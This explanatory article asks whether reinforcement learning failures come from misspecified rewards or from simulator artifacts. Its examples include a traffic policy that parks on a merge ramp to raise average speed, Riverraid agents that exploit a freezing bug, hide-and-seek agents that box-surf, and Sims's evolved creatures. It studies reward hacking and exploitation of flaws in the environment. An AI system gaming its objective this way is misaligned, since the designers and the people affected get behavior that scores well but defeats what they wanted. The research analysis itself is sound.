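# Simulator Artifacts and Reward Misspecification: Two Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Failures in Simulation

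## How a policy is trained in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that it tends to score higher next time. Trial and error with real robots or on real roads is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers do much of it in a simulator, a program that computes what would happen if the robot or car took a given action. Sometimes the trained program scores well by doing something nobody wanted. The mistake may be in the score or in the simulated world.

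In one hypothetical case, an engineer scores a simulated delivery robot by the number of parcels that leave its tray each hour. The trained robot tips all its parcels onto the pavement outside the depot.

A second engineer scores the same robot by how many parcels it delivers to the right door, but her simulator fails to detect collisions with thin objects at high speed. The trained robot takes the shortest route at full speed, passing through garden fences.

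The first robot would behave just as badly on a real street. The second would hit the first fence.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers describe both cases as a Markov decision process. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of every vehicle on a road. An action is something the program can do, such as accelerating at half a metre per second squared. The transition function, or dynamics, takes a state and an action and gives the probability of each possible next state. ("Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.) The reward function gives a number for each step. The policy is the rule that picks the action, and training changes this rule. In most practical problems the policy works from an observation, which is a partial view of the state, such as a car's own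 speed and the distance to the car ahead.

A policy that runs from some starting state produces a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ Their discounted return is

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37 percent of its face value. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is the return it earns on average, and training is a search for a policy with a high value.

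*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper on errors in simulated dynamics, has convenient names for the two halves of this set-up. An "environment" is the process without its reward function, and a "task" is the process without its transition function. The value of a policy combines the two:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F(s,a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F(s,a)$ is the average number of times the policy does so, with later visits discounted. The designer writes $R$, while the simulator fixes $F$ for any given policy because the transition function determines where each action leads. A policy can therefore gain value by spending time where $R$ is too high or by reaching high-reward states through transitions that are impossible in reality, and the training algorithm receives one total in either case.

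The same division appears in software. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, in which the training code passes an action to a function called "step" and the simulated world moves forward. *An Architecture for Unattended Containerized (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Webots* (2024) applies that interface to a wheeled robot in the Webots simulator, where each step returns a new observation and a reward. It uses two reward functions for the robot, one that gives a reward at every step and one that gives a reward only when the episode ends. Switching between them requires editing one function, with no change to the simulated physics.

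The simulator and the reward function are less separate than they appear in the code, because the reward function takes the simulated state as its input. If the simulator puts the delivery robot on the far side of a fence by mistake, even a sensible reward function will reward the delivery.

The true reward is the score that represents what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the one they use in training. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that the two differ because designers settle for something easier to measure or optimize. Their example is a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but can only count clicks and minutes watched. In traffic control, the goal may be to cut travel time across a whole city, which nobody can compute until the trips are over, but the learning algorithm needs a reward at every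 step. Designers therefore reward short queues, short waits or high speeds. Chen, Carley and colleagues (2023) observe in *Purpose in the Machine* that such step-by-step rewards rarely line up directly with the system-level goal. A misspecified reward is a proxy that ranks some behaviors differently from the true reward.

### Why training finds the errors

Policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, work roughly as follows. The algorithm runs the current policy in the simulator many times and records the return of each run. It then shifts the policy's parameters to make the actions that came before high returns more probable, regardless of why those returns were high, and repeats the process.

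Even rare errors can matter in training. Suppose an ordinary run scores 100 points, but a run that triggers an error in the reward or the dynamics scores 500. An untrained policy triggers the error once in a thousand runs, so its average score is 100.4, and an engineer who looks at averages will not notice the extra 0.4. But a policy that triggers the error every time scores 500, and the algorithm moves toward that policy once it has sampled the error a few times. The frequency of an error before training is therefore a very poor guide to its frequency afterwards.

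Training steers a policy toward errors that raise its score and away from errors that lower it. Avoiding an error may make the policy miss something that would have worked in reality, but it does not produce a falsely high score. Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy takes advantage of an error in the dynamics, and usually reward hacking when the error is in the reward, though they disagree about whether the second term also covers simulator bugs.

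Random errors behave differently. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when random noise with an average of zero corrupts the rewards. For REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, it shows that the noise leaves the estimated direction of improvement correct on average and adds at most some variance, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. Because these errors differ each time, they average out. The danger comes from flaws the policy can return to after finding them once. A flaw that no run reaches does no harm, at least until a longer training run or a more exploratory algorithm reaches it.

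### What a simulator computes

Three kinds of simulator supply most of the examples in this debate, and they go wrong in different ways because they compute different things.

A physics engine, such as MuJoCo, Bullet or PhysX, computes how bodies move and touch. At each small time step it adds up the forces on every body, works out the contact forces that keep solid objects from passing through one another, and updates speeds and positions. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the engine from the simulation platform around it, such as Gazebo or Isaac Sim, which adds the scenery, the cameras and other sensors, the robot models and the benchmark tasks. People wrote the engine's equations, so its errors are mostly approximations they chose, such as a simplified friction law, a contact that gives slightly, or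 a time step too long for a fast collision.

Instead of such equations, a learned world model usually has a neural network fitted to recordings. The network predicts the next observation, or a compressed internal version of it, from past observations and actions. Wong and colleagues point out that these models depend on finite data, often from a narrow range of tasks, and that users generally cannot set friction or geometry in them as they can in an engine. In the methods that Timor and colleagues study, a second learned model supplies the reward, and the policy's updates use only imagined runs. Both the reward and the transitions are then estimates that can be wrong, so the division between a designer who writes the reward and a simulator that supplies the transitions no longer holds. *WoVR* (2026), which presents a method for training robot policies inside a world model, describes the typical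 failure. Prediction errors accumulate over a long imagined run until the model shows something plausible but physically incorrect. Sometimes this includes a success that would not have happened, and training rewards the policy for it.

A traffic microsimulator moves each vehicle separately, in steps of about a second or less. It stores the road network as a graph, with intersections as nodes and roads as edges, and gives every vehicle a route. At each step, a car-following model sets each vehicle's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed, and a second set of rules controls lane changes. The simulator's accuracy depends mostly on how well it models drivers' behavior, and it includes little physics. In the two simulators that Chen and colleagues compare, for example, a vehicle that completes a standard lane change jumps instantly to the next lane.

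### The Intelligent Driver Model

One car-following model turns up again and again in reinforcement learning research on traffic. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used the Intelligent Driver Model to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives a driver's acceleration as

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,(1 - p - q), \qquad p = (v/v_0)^{\delta}, \qquad q = (s^*/s)^2$$

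where the driver's desired gap is

$$s^* = s_0 + Tv + v\,\Delta v \,/\, (2\sqrt{ab})$$

The letters follow traffic engineering, so $s$ is now a gap and not a state, and $a$ is an acceleration and not an action. The driver's speed is $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap to the car ahead is $s$, and $\Delta v$ is the driver's speed minus the leader's. The other symbols are fixed parameters:

- $v_0$, the speed the driver would choose on an empty road
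- $T$, the time gap the driver wants to keep
- $s_0$, the distance the driver leaves in standing traffic
- $a$, the maximum acceleration, and $b$, a comfortable rate of braking
- $\delta$, which controls how acceleration fades as the car nears $v_0$

The part $1 - p$ makes the car speed up toward $v_0$. The term $q$ makes it brake when the gap is smaller than the desired gap $s^*$, which grows when the car is closing in on the leader.

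Suppose a driver at 20 m/s is 40 metres behind a car doing 15 m/s, with the round values $v_0 = 30$ m/s, $T = 1$ s, $a = 1$ m/s², $b = 1.5$ m/s², $\delta = 4$ and $s_0 = 2$ m. The desired gap is $2 + 20 + 100/(2\sqrt{1.5})$, or about 62.8 metres. The acceleration is $1 - 0.20 - 2.47$, or about −1.7 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. If the leader were also doing 20 m/s, the desired gap would fall to 22 metres and the acceleration would be about +0.5 m/s².

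The simulated driver's behavior depends as much on the parameters as on the formula. Treiber and colleagues used a longer time gap (1.6 s), a lower maximum acceleration (0.73 m/s²), a comfortable braking rate of 1.67 m/s² and a desired speed of 120 km/h. With those values, the driver in the example brakes at about 2.2 m/s², a third harder than with the earlier values. Someone has to choose these parameters, and their choices become part of the transition function that a policy trains against.

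Treiber and colleagues also designed the model so that its drivers do not run into the car ahead. In an emergency, a simulated driver brakes harder than necessary and brings the situation back under control. This suits a study of congestion, where crashes would only interrupt the simulation. It also means that a policy training in this traffic encounters drivers who are unusually good at avoiding collisions.

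### SUMO and Flow

SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) is an open-source traffic microsimulator. According to the German Aerospace Center's *SUMO User Documentation*, the centre's employees do most of the development. The documentation also lists TraCI, a control interface that lets another program interact with a running simulation. Chen and colleagues date SUMO's first release to 2001 and say it is the simulator researchers use most often to train deep reinforcement learning systems for transportation.

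SUMO's default driver follows the Krauss model, with the Intelligent Driver Model as an option. The German Aerospace Center's *Car-Following-Models* page shows how much of the drivers' behavior depends on default settings. Drivers can react at every simulation step, so their reaction time equals the step length, which is one second unless the user changes it. A user who shortens the step to a tenth of a second for accuracy also shortens every driver's reaction time to a tenth of a second, unless they set reaction time with a separate parameter. Passenger cars brake at no more than 4.5 m/s² in normal driving and can reach 9 m/s² in an emergency.

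Flow connects SUMO to reinforcement learning software. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (*Flow*, 2017) built it to study roads where a few automated vehicles drive among many human-driven ones. They split each problem into modules: the road network, the vehicles, what each vehicle observes, the control rules, the traffic dynamics, the starting positions, and the metrics from which the designer composes the reward.

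Wu and colleagues' first experiment illustrates the parts of a decision process. Twenty-two cars drive around a single-lane ring between 220 and 270 metres long. Twenty-one of them follow the Intelligent Driver Model with some random noise, and on their own such cars form the stop-and-go waves seen on motorways. The policy controls the remaining car. It observes only that car's speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed between the two. A run lasts 300 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, and for the first 75 seconds the car drives like the others so that waves can form. The reward combines the average speed of all 22 vehicles with a penalty for accelerating. Wu and colleagues report that a small neural network learned to remove the waves. That result depends on the reward they wrote and on the formula that controls the 21 simulated drivers, and one could question either.

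### Where simulation and reality differ

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in reality, measured the same way in both. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) traces the gap to four parts of the decision process.

- Observation: a simulator often hands the policy the complete and exact state, while real sensors miss things, add noise and have limited resolution.
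- Action: simulated actions are often coarse and take effect at once. Real machinery moves continuously and responds late.
- Transition: the same action in the same state leads to different next states, or to the same ones with different probabilities.
- Reward: designers tend to write the reward with the simulator in front of them, so it may not cover situations that arise only outside. Delayed or coarse actions also change the rewards that follow from them.

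Wong and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into a perception gap and an action-dynamics gap, with no separate category for the reward. This grouping affects which problems researchers look for. A badly chosen reward can also cause failures when there is no sim-to-real gap. The robot that dumps its parcels outside the depot would earn the same high proxy score on a real pavement as in a flawless simulator.

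Real cases are often harder to classify than those of the two delivery robots. Pan and colleagues trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid with a reward for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game keeps running. The bug is plainly a fault in the simulator, but the reward function also gave a high reward to a plane that goes nowhere.

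Researchers disagree about whether the reward is at fault whenever a policy does something unwanted, because a better reward would have forbidden it, or the simulator is at fault whenever the trick would fail in reality. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, puts gamed training signals and broken environment constraints under separate headings but calls its categories "somewhat overlapping". Researchers also dispute whether these are two different faults or one fault described in two ways, and whether an experiment could separate them. For traffic simulators, another question is whether a model that engineers have tuned to human drivers remains accurate once a learned driver is optimizing against it. It is also unclear how much weight regulators and other road users should give to a policy's safety record when that record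 comes only from simulation.

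## The view that the reward function is at fault

People who blame the reward function point out that the training algorithm found a policy with a high return, as it was designed to do. If the designers dislike the resulting behavior, they must have written a reward function that scores it highly, and a more accurate simulator would have led to the same behavior in more realistic surroundings. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object to the term "reward hacking" because it unfairly blames an agent for correctly optimizing a flawed reward function.

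The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in which researchers kept the simulator fixed and changed only the reward.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

Before 2022, researchers had collected many anecdotes about reward hacking but had done little systematic work on it. Pan and colleagues studied it in four simulators. The first was the traffic simulator Flow. The second modeled the spread of COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas, with a policy that raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing rules each day. In the third, the policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth was the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

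For each simulator they wrote down what the designers want and one or more proxies for it, nine proxies in all. They trained policies on each proxy and then scored them on the true reward. The proxies are of three types:

- Misweighting: the proxy has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions. It might count both travel time and acceleration (a stand-in for carbon emissions) but give acceleration too little weight.
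- Ontological: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of average commute time as a measure of congestion.
- Scope: the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
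|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
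| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Ontological | Yes | No |

The last two columns describe what happened as Pan and colleagues increased the number of parameters in the policy's neural network by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly when the network passed a certain size. Smaller policies behaved acceptably, and larger ones behaved in a qualitatively different way. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. A designer who had tested the reward only on small networks would have had little warning of them.

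Making the policy more capable in other ways could also lower the true reward. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic policy choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward dropped. In Riverraid, they used a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement. Longer training on it raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one, although the table shows no harm from larger networks there.

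Whether a policy counts as a failure can depend on whose interests the true reward represents, and no improvement to the simulated patient would settle that. In the diabetes case, the larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward is the patient's expected bill, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also uses a diabetes simulator, but treats health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. People who blame the reward can count this in their favor, but it also means that some of the failures are failures only because of the true reward the researchers chose. Many people would prefer the COVID-19 policy that "failed", since it kept intensive care use low by imposing restrictions early, at a political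 cost that the proxy ignored.

### The car that parks on the ramp

The traffic merge is more clear-cut, because almost nobody would defend what the policy did.

In a traffic simulation, cars on a ramp try to merge onto a straight highway. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The policy controls the acceleration of the rest, and it observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The designers want short commutes without harsh acceleration. Their proxy reward replaces commute time with average speed, which seems nearly equivalent because trips are short when traffic moves fast.

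With small networks, the policy learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. With larger networks, it learned to park its car on the ramp. The highway cars no longer had to brake for merging cars, and they far outnumbered the ramp cars, so the average speed rose. But the average commute got much longer because the parked car never reached its destination.

Parking a car on the ramp can give a higher mean speed than merging it. Suppose 19 cars drive on the highway at 25 m/s and one sits on the ramp. The mean speed is 19 × 25 / 20, or 23.75 m/s. If the ramp car merges and all 20 cars then drive at 23 m/s, the mean falls to 23 m/s, which is 0.75 m/s lower.

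More generally, let $n$ highway cars drive at speed $v$ while the ramp car waits, and let all $n+1$ cars drive at a lower speed $u$ if it merges. Parking gets the higher score when

$$\frac{nv}{n+1} > u, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \frac{v-u}{v} > \frac{1}{n+1}$$

So parking earns more reward whenever the merge slows the highway by a larger fraction than the ramp car's share of all the cars. In the example, the merge slows the highway by 8 percent, and the ramp car makes up 5 percent of the cars.

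This assumes that the slowdown lasts. If the traffic recovers to 25 m/s, the merged car raises the average from then on, while a parked car never does. Pan and colleagues list a run length of 270 steps for this road, and the slowdown in the example would have to last at least 169 of them for parking to score higher. One merge might not disturb traffic for that long, but a steady stream of merging cars could. Robohub, a robotics news site, says that in the merge scenario from Flow's benchmark set, an aggressive merge causes a shockwave that lowers the average speed of the whole system.

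The cars behind the parked one matter even more. Laidlaw and colleagues, who reran the merge experiment, report that the stopped car blocks the cars behind it and that the proxy is the average speed of all cars. If $k$ cars are stuck on the ramp, including the parked one, the condition becomes

$$\frac{v-u}{v} > \frac{k}{n+k}$$

With $k = 2$ in the example, the mean speed is 19 × 25 / 21, or about 22.6 m/s. This is less than 23, so a single car waiting behind the parked one is enough to make merging the better choice. The trained policy parked anyway, so presumably merging was more disruptive in the simulator than in the example, or the simulator had more highway cars per ramp car.

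The edge of the simulated road may also have helped. A short ramp holds only a few cars. If later arrivals cannot enter the simulation until there is space, an average over the cars in the simulation leaves them out, so the queue stops lowering the score further once the ramp is full. Neither paper's description of the merge gives the number of cars that queue there, so it is unclear how much the result depends on this.

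### Was it the simulator after all?

Several features of the simulation support the view that the simulator is at fault. The run stops after 270 steps, so a wait that would last all afternoon on a real road lasts a few minutes at most. The modeled road is short, and there are no other streets for the queue to block. Traffic engineers have rules about how much road and time a model should cover. The simulated drivers follow their formula, and those behind the parked car never honk, squeeze past or call the police.

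But the same road, run length and drivers are harmless with a better reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy directly on the true reward in this simulator, and it scored about −930, where numbers closer to zero are better. A policy that imitates the Intelligent Driver Model scored −2,280, and the policy trained on average speed scored −57,380, about 25 times worse than the imitation. The designers could have avoided this with Flow's built-in rewards, which, according to its documentation, include the average delay of specified vehicles as well as average velocity.

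This comparison is strong evidence that the reward was at fault, but it does not quite rule out a flaw in the simulator. A simulator flaw may cause harm only under some rewards, so repairing the reward can hide it. The reward explanation is convincing here because a real car could also stop on a ramp, as the parked car does in the simulation.

Longer runs would probably not have stopped the policy from parking. Laidlaw and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so everything after step 270 gets less than 7 percent of the total weight. In a longer run, the passengers would wait longer, but the incentive to park would barely change.

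In most of the cases where hacking occurred, Pan and colleagues found a high positive correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of a policy. This counts against another complaint, that they simply chose a bad proxy. The exception was the merge task with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative, so it is hardly surprising that optimizing the proxy went badly.

Whether higher average speeds go with shorter commutes depends on whose driving is measured. Pan and colleagues took their correlations from policies in training, one from the first percent of training and one at its highest proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation under human-like driving, since people hardly ever stop on a ramp and stay there. A designer who studied ordinary traffic before choosing average speed as the reward would have found nothing wrong with it.

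The reward would still be misspecified on a real ramp, because an average-speed reward has no term for a passenger who never arrives, and the inequalities above apply to real cars as well as simulated ones. Nobody has measured whether parking would still be the best way to earn the reward. That depends on how much real drivers slow down for a merging car, how many change lanes instead, how long the queue gets, and whether highway drivers brake when they see a car stopped beside the road. If these conditions differ from the simulation, a policy trained on the same bad reward might merge politely or exploit the reward in some other way.

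The benchmark's designers knew that smoother traffic might be unfair to someone. Slides for *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning in Mixed Autonomy Traffic* list as an open question whether reinforcement learning can find the social optimum "without unfair penalties". The parked car is penalized unfairly, and traffic as a whole still does not reach the social optimum.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

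One can also find mistakes in a reward function without running a simulator. Knox and colleagues did this for autonomous driving, reviewing 19 published papers and examining 10 closely. They often wrote to the researchers for details that the papers had left out. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes.

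Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before the reward function favored leaving it parked. The calculation is easy for a simple reward that gives $g$ points per kilometre of progress and takes away $C$ points for a collision. A car that crashes once every $D$ kilometres earns $gD - C$ between crashes, while a parked car earns nothing. Driving therefore beats parking whenever

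$$D > C/g$$

If a reward function gives 10 points per kilometre and subtracts 20 per collision, a car that crashes every three kilometres still scores higher by driving than by staying parked. For driving to score higher only when the car averages more than a million kilometres per collision, the designer would have to set the penalty at 10 million points.

By this measure, none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have approved a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

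Researchers keep collision penalties low because a policy crashes constantly early in training, and under a realistic penalty it may learn to stay put and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. They object to leaving such training aids in the final reward without comment. In their judgment, 13 of the 19 papers rewarded hints about how to drive, such as staying near the center of the lane or not changing lanes, along with the outcomes that matter. A penalty for changing lanes will sometimes discourage a driver from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

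These calculations are good evidence about the reward functions but weaker evidence about trained policies. A reward function can score a crash higher than staying parked and still produce a policy that drives reasonably well, because in most situations the policy can also drive on without crashing. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the papers they reviewed. They think this may be because researchers designed the rewards by trial and error, adjusting them whenever a trained policy did something obviously bad. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. Trial and error catches the failures that appear during design, with one algorithm and a certain amount of training, but a larger network or a longer run may produce others, as happened with the ramp.

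In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that driving rewards still often use speed or distance traveled to represent progress. A car can earn such a reward while driving away from its destination. They also repeat a warning from Knox and colleagues about a car that meets an obstacle blocking its path. If the car loses a point for every second it waits, and a collision loses it 100 points and ends the episode, then waiting more than 100 seconds loses more points than crashing immediately. A human driver would wait or turn around. Many rewards also apply the same penalty to every collision, whether the car scrapes something at walking speed or hits a pedestrian at high speed.

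### When a proxy stops tracking the true reward

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Skalse and colleagues study which proxies are safe to optimize when designers cannot write down the true reward. They hold the environment fixed, so only the reward can be wrong. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the paper found a proxy to be unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling or trivially rates every policy the same.

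This requirement is so strict because a policy's value is a total of rewards weighted by visit counts, and any change of policy changes those counts. Unless the proxy and the true reward give the same relative weights to every possible change, some change will raise one total and lower the other. Average speed and commute time fail this test, as does practically every proxy that anyone would use.

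Laidlaw and colleagues propose a looser definition. They start with a base policy that represents ordinary behavior, such as human-like driving. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. On this definition, average speed is a good proxy for the merge until optimizing it produces behavior outside the range where the correlation held, such as the parked car.

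This also suggests a remedy, which is to penalize a policy for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on how badly things can then go. Let $P$ be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and $T$ the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy, and let $r$ be the correlation. Then

$$T \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

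Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the two policies' visit frequencies differ. It is one less than the average ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's, weighted by how often the new policy does each thing. The bound applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. With $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. With $\chi^2 = 9$, the bound allows it to fall by as much as one standard deviation. A proxy gain that would be reassuring after small changes to ordinary driving is therefore worrying if the policy got it by doing something drivers almost never do.

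To apply the penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The easier they are to tell apart, the larger the deduction from the reward. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO. Penalizing visits to unusual states works better in some settings than the more common approach of penalizing unusual actions. In the diabetes simulator, for example, slightly reducing each insulin dose looks harmless when each dose is judged alone, but it eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

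On the merge, the best version of ORPO scored −1,150, about half the loss of human-like driving and close to the −930 of a policy trained on the true reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty, which a real designer could not do. With a penalty a quarter as strong, the score fell back to about −54,000.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to prepare for a true reward that nobody knows. Their method considers every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy, finds the one under which the current policy does worst, and trains the policy to improve on that. On the merge, with an assumed correlation of 0.3, the worst-case score was −268, against −19,600 for ORPO. Under the actual true reward, however, the new method did less well, with 12.70 against 16.91.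 (Liu and colleagues rescale their scores so that the base policy gets zero, so these numbers are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

The improvement in the worst case is less impressive than it looks. No traffic engineer would write most of the reward functions the method guards against. When Liu and colleagues allowed only weighted sums of speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, ORPO's worst case was −0.69 and the new method's was −0.06. The result also depends on the assumed correlation. A policy trained with 0.5 instead of 0.3 had a worst case of about −19,500 on the original test, nearly the same as ORPO's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose this number.

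Both methods assume that the simulator is correct and that the reward may be wrong. Their success is only weak evidence that the reward was the problem, because a policy that stays close to human-like driving will also avoid any simulator bug that such driving does not trigger.

### The frozen plane

Pan and colleagues report one case that does not fit their own explanation, the Riverraid bug that freezes the plane. The proxy in that experiment rewarded what they call a "pacifist run", meaning long survival with few shots, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. The game gives points for passing checkpoints as well as for shooting. The larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints. The proxy and the true reward therefore rose together, so the table has a "no" for this proxy.

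Some agents found the bug instead. A plane that does not move cannot hit anything and has no need to shoot, so it earned a high pacifist reward throughout the run.

A defender of the reward view can reply that Pan and colleagues should have rewarded forward movement. That would have worked, but so would fixing the bug. Blaming the reward is less natural here than in the merge example, where the designer could have anticipated a stopped car because cars stop all the time. The designer of the pacifist reward could have anticipated the frozen plane only by knowing about a fault in the program. The same reward worked well for the agents that never found that fault.

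## The view that the simulator is at fault: physics engines and learned models

Many other bugs resemble the one that froze the Riverraid plane. In a good share of the famous reward hacking cases, the reward fairly described what the designers wanted, and the policy earned it through something that could not happen outside the program.

One way to recognize a simulator fault is to imagine the policy earning the same score in reality. If the designers would be pleased with the result, the reward is probably fine. They would not be pleased with a real ramp full of parked cars, however fast the highway traffic moved, so in that case the reward is probably at fault.

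### Surfing on a box

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment passes this check easily, because its reward is almost identical to the rules of the game. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed small teams of hiders and seekers in a play area with movable boxes, ramps and walls, simulated in MuJoCo. Agents could move, grab a nearby object or lock it in place. At each step the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The only other term was a penalty for straying far outside the play area, added because hiders had learned to run away forever.

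After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million episodes in all, the seekers began to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

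The ride works because the "move" action applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground, and applies no opposite force to anything else. The "grab" action binds the agent to an object, so an agent on top of a box it has grabbed can push itself forward and take the box along. A person who tried this on a real box would have to push backward on it with their feet to move forward. The two forces would cancel, and the box would stay roughly where it is.

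MuJoCo correctly computed the motion that follows from a force no real body could produce. The error was in how the researchers modeled the agents' muscles, so a more accurate engine would not have helped.

The hiders found a trick that did exploit the engine's handling of contact. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, and it went through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use it. A hard push at an awkward angle can drive one body deep into another before the contact forces push it back, which probably happened here. The technology site Packt Hub lists a similar trick by the seekers, who ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air.

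Baker and colleagues count box surfing among the six strategies the agents developed, but they also list it as an exploit of "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". Both descriptions are reasonable. Surfing is legal and rather clever within the simulation, and the hiders legally countered it by locking every box before they built their shelter. Surfing is a failure only because the researchers wanted skills that made sense in the physical world. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that agents quite often exploit an environment or a physics engine in ways its builders did not intend.

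### Older cases from artificial evolution

Failures like these go back at least to the 1990s. Many involve evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the highest scorers in a population instead of adjusting a single policy. These algorithms favor score-raising errors for the same reason that reinforcement learning does. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from this field, including one about a project that produced both kinds of fault.

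In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. On land, he scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like crawling. Instead, the creatures grew tall and stiff and fell over, briefly reaching a high speed. A real tower would also pick up speed as it fell, so the score was at fault. In water, some creatures shot forward by twitching small body parts very quickly. The simulator was at fault here, because no real animal could reach such speeds that way, and the score was right to reward fast swimming.

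The swimmers were exploiting Euler's method, the simplest way to compute motion. It assumes that speeds and accelerations stay constant during each time step $h$, which is never quite true. For a weight that bounces on a spring $f$ times a second, the method multiplies the energy at every step by

$$1 + (2\pi f h)^2$$

although the energy of a real spring without friction stays the same. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4 percent in energy each second, which an engineer might never notice. A weight that bounces ten times a second finishes each second with about 51 times the energy it had at the start. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but their error also grew with the speed of the motion, so fast twitching gave them free energy.

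Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that adjusted its time step to each robot's body. It used shorter steps for bodies with many cells, which were assumed to be less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps and made the simulation less accurate. Between steps, their lowest cells sank into the floor, and the engine applied a force to push them back out. This made the robots vibrate, which moved them across the ground.

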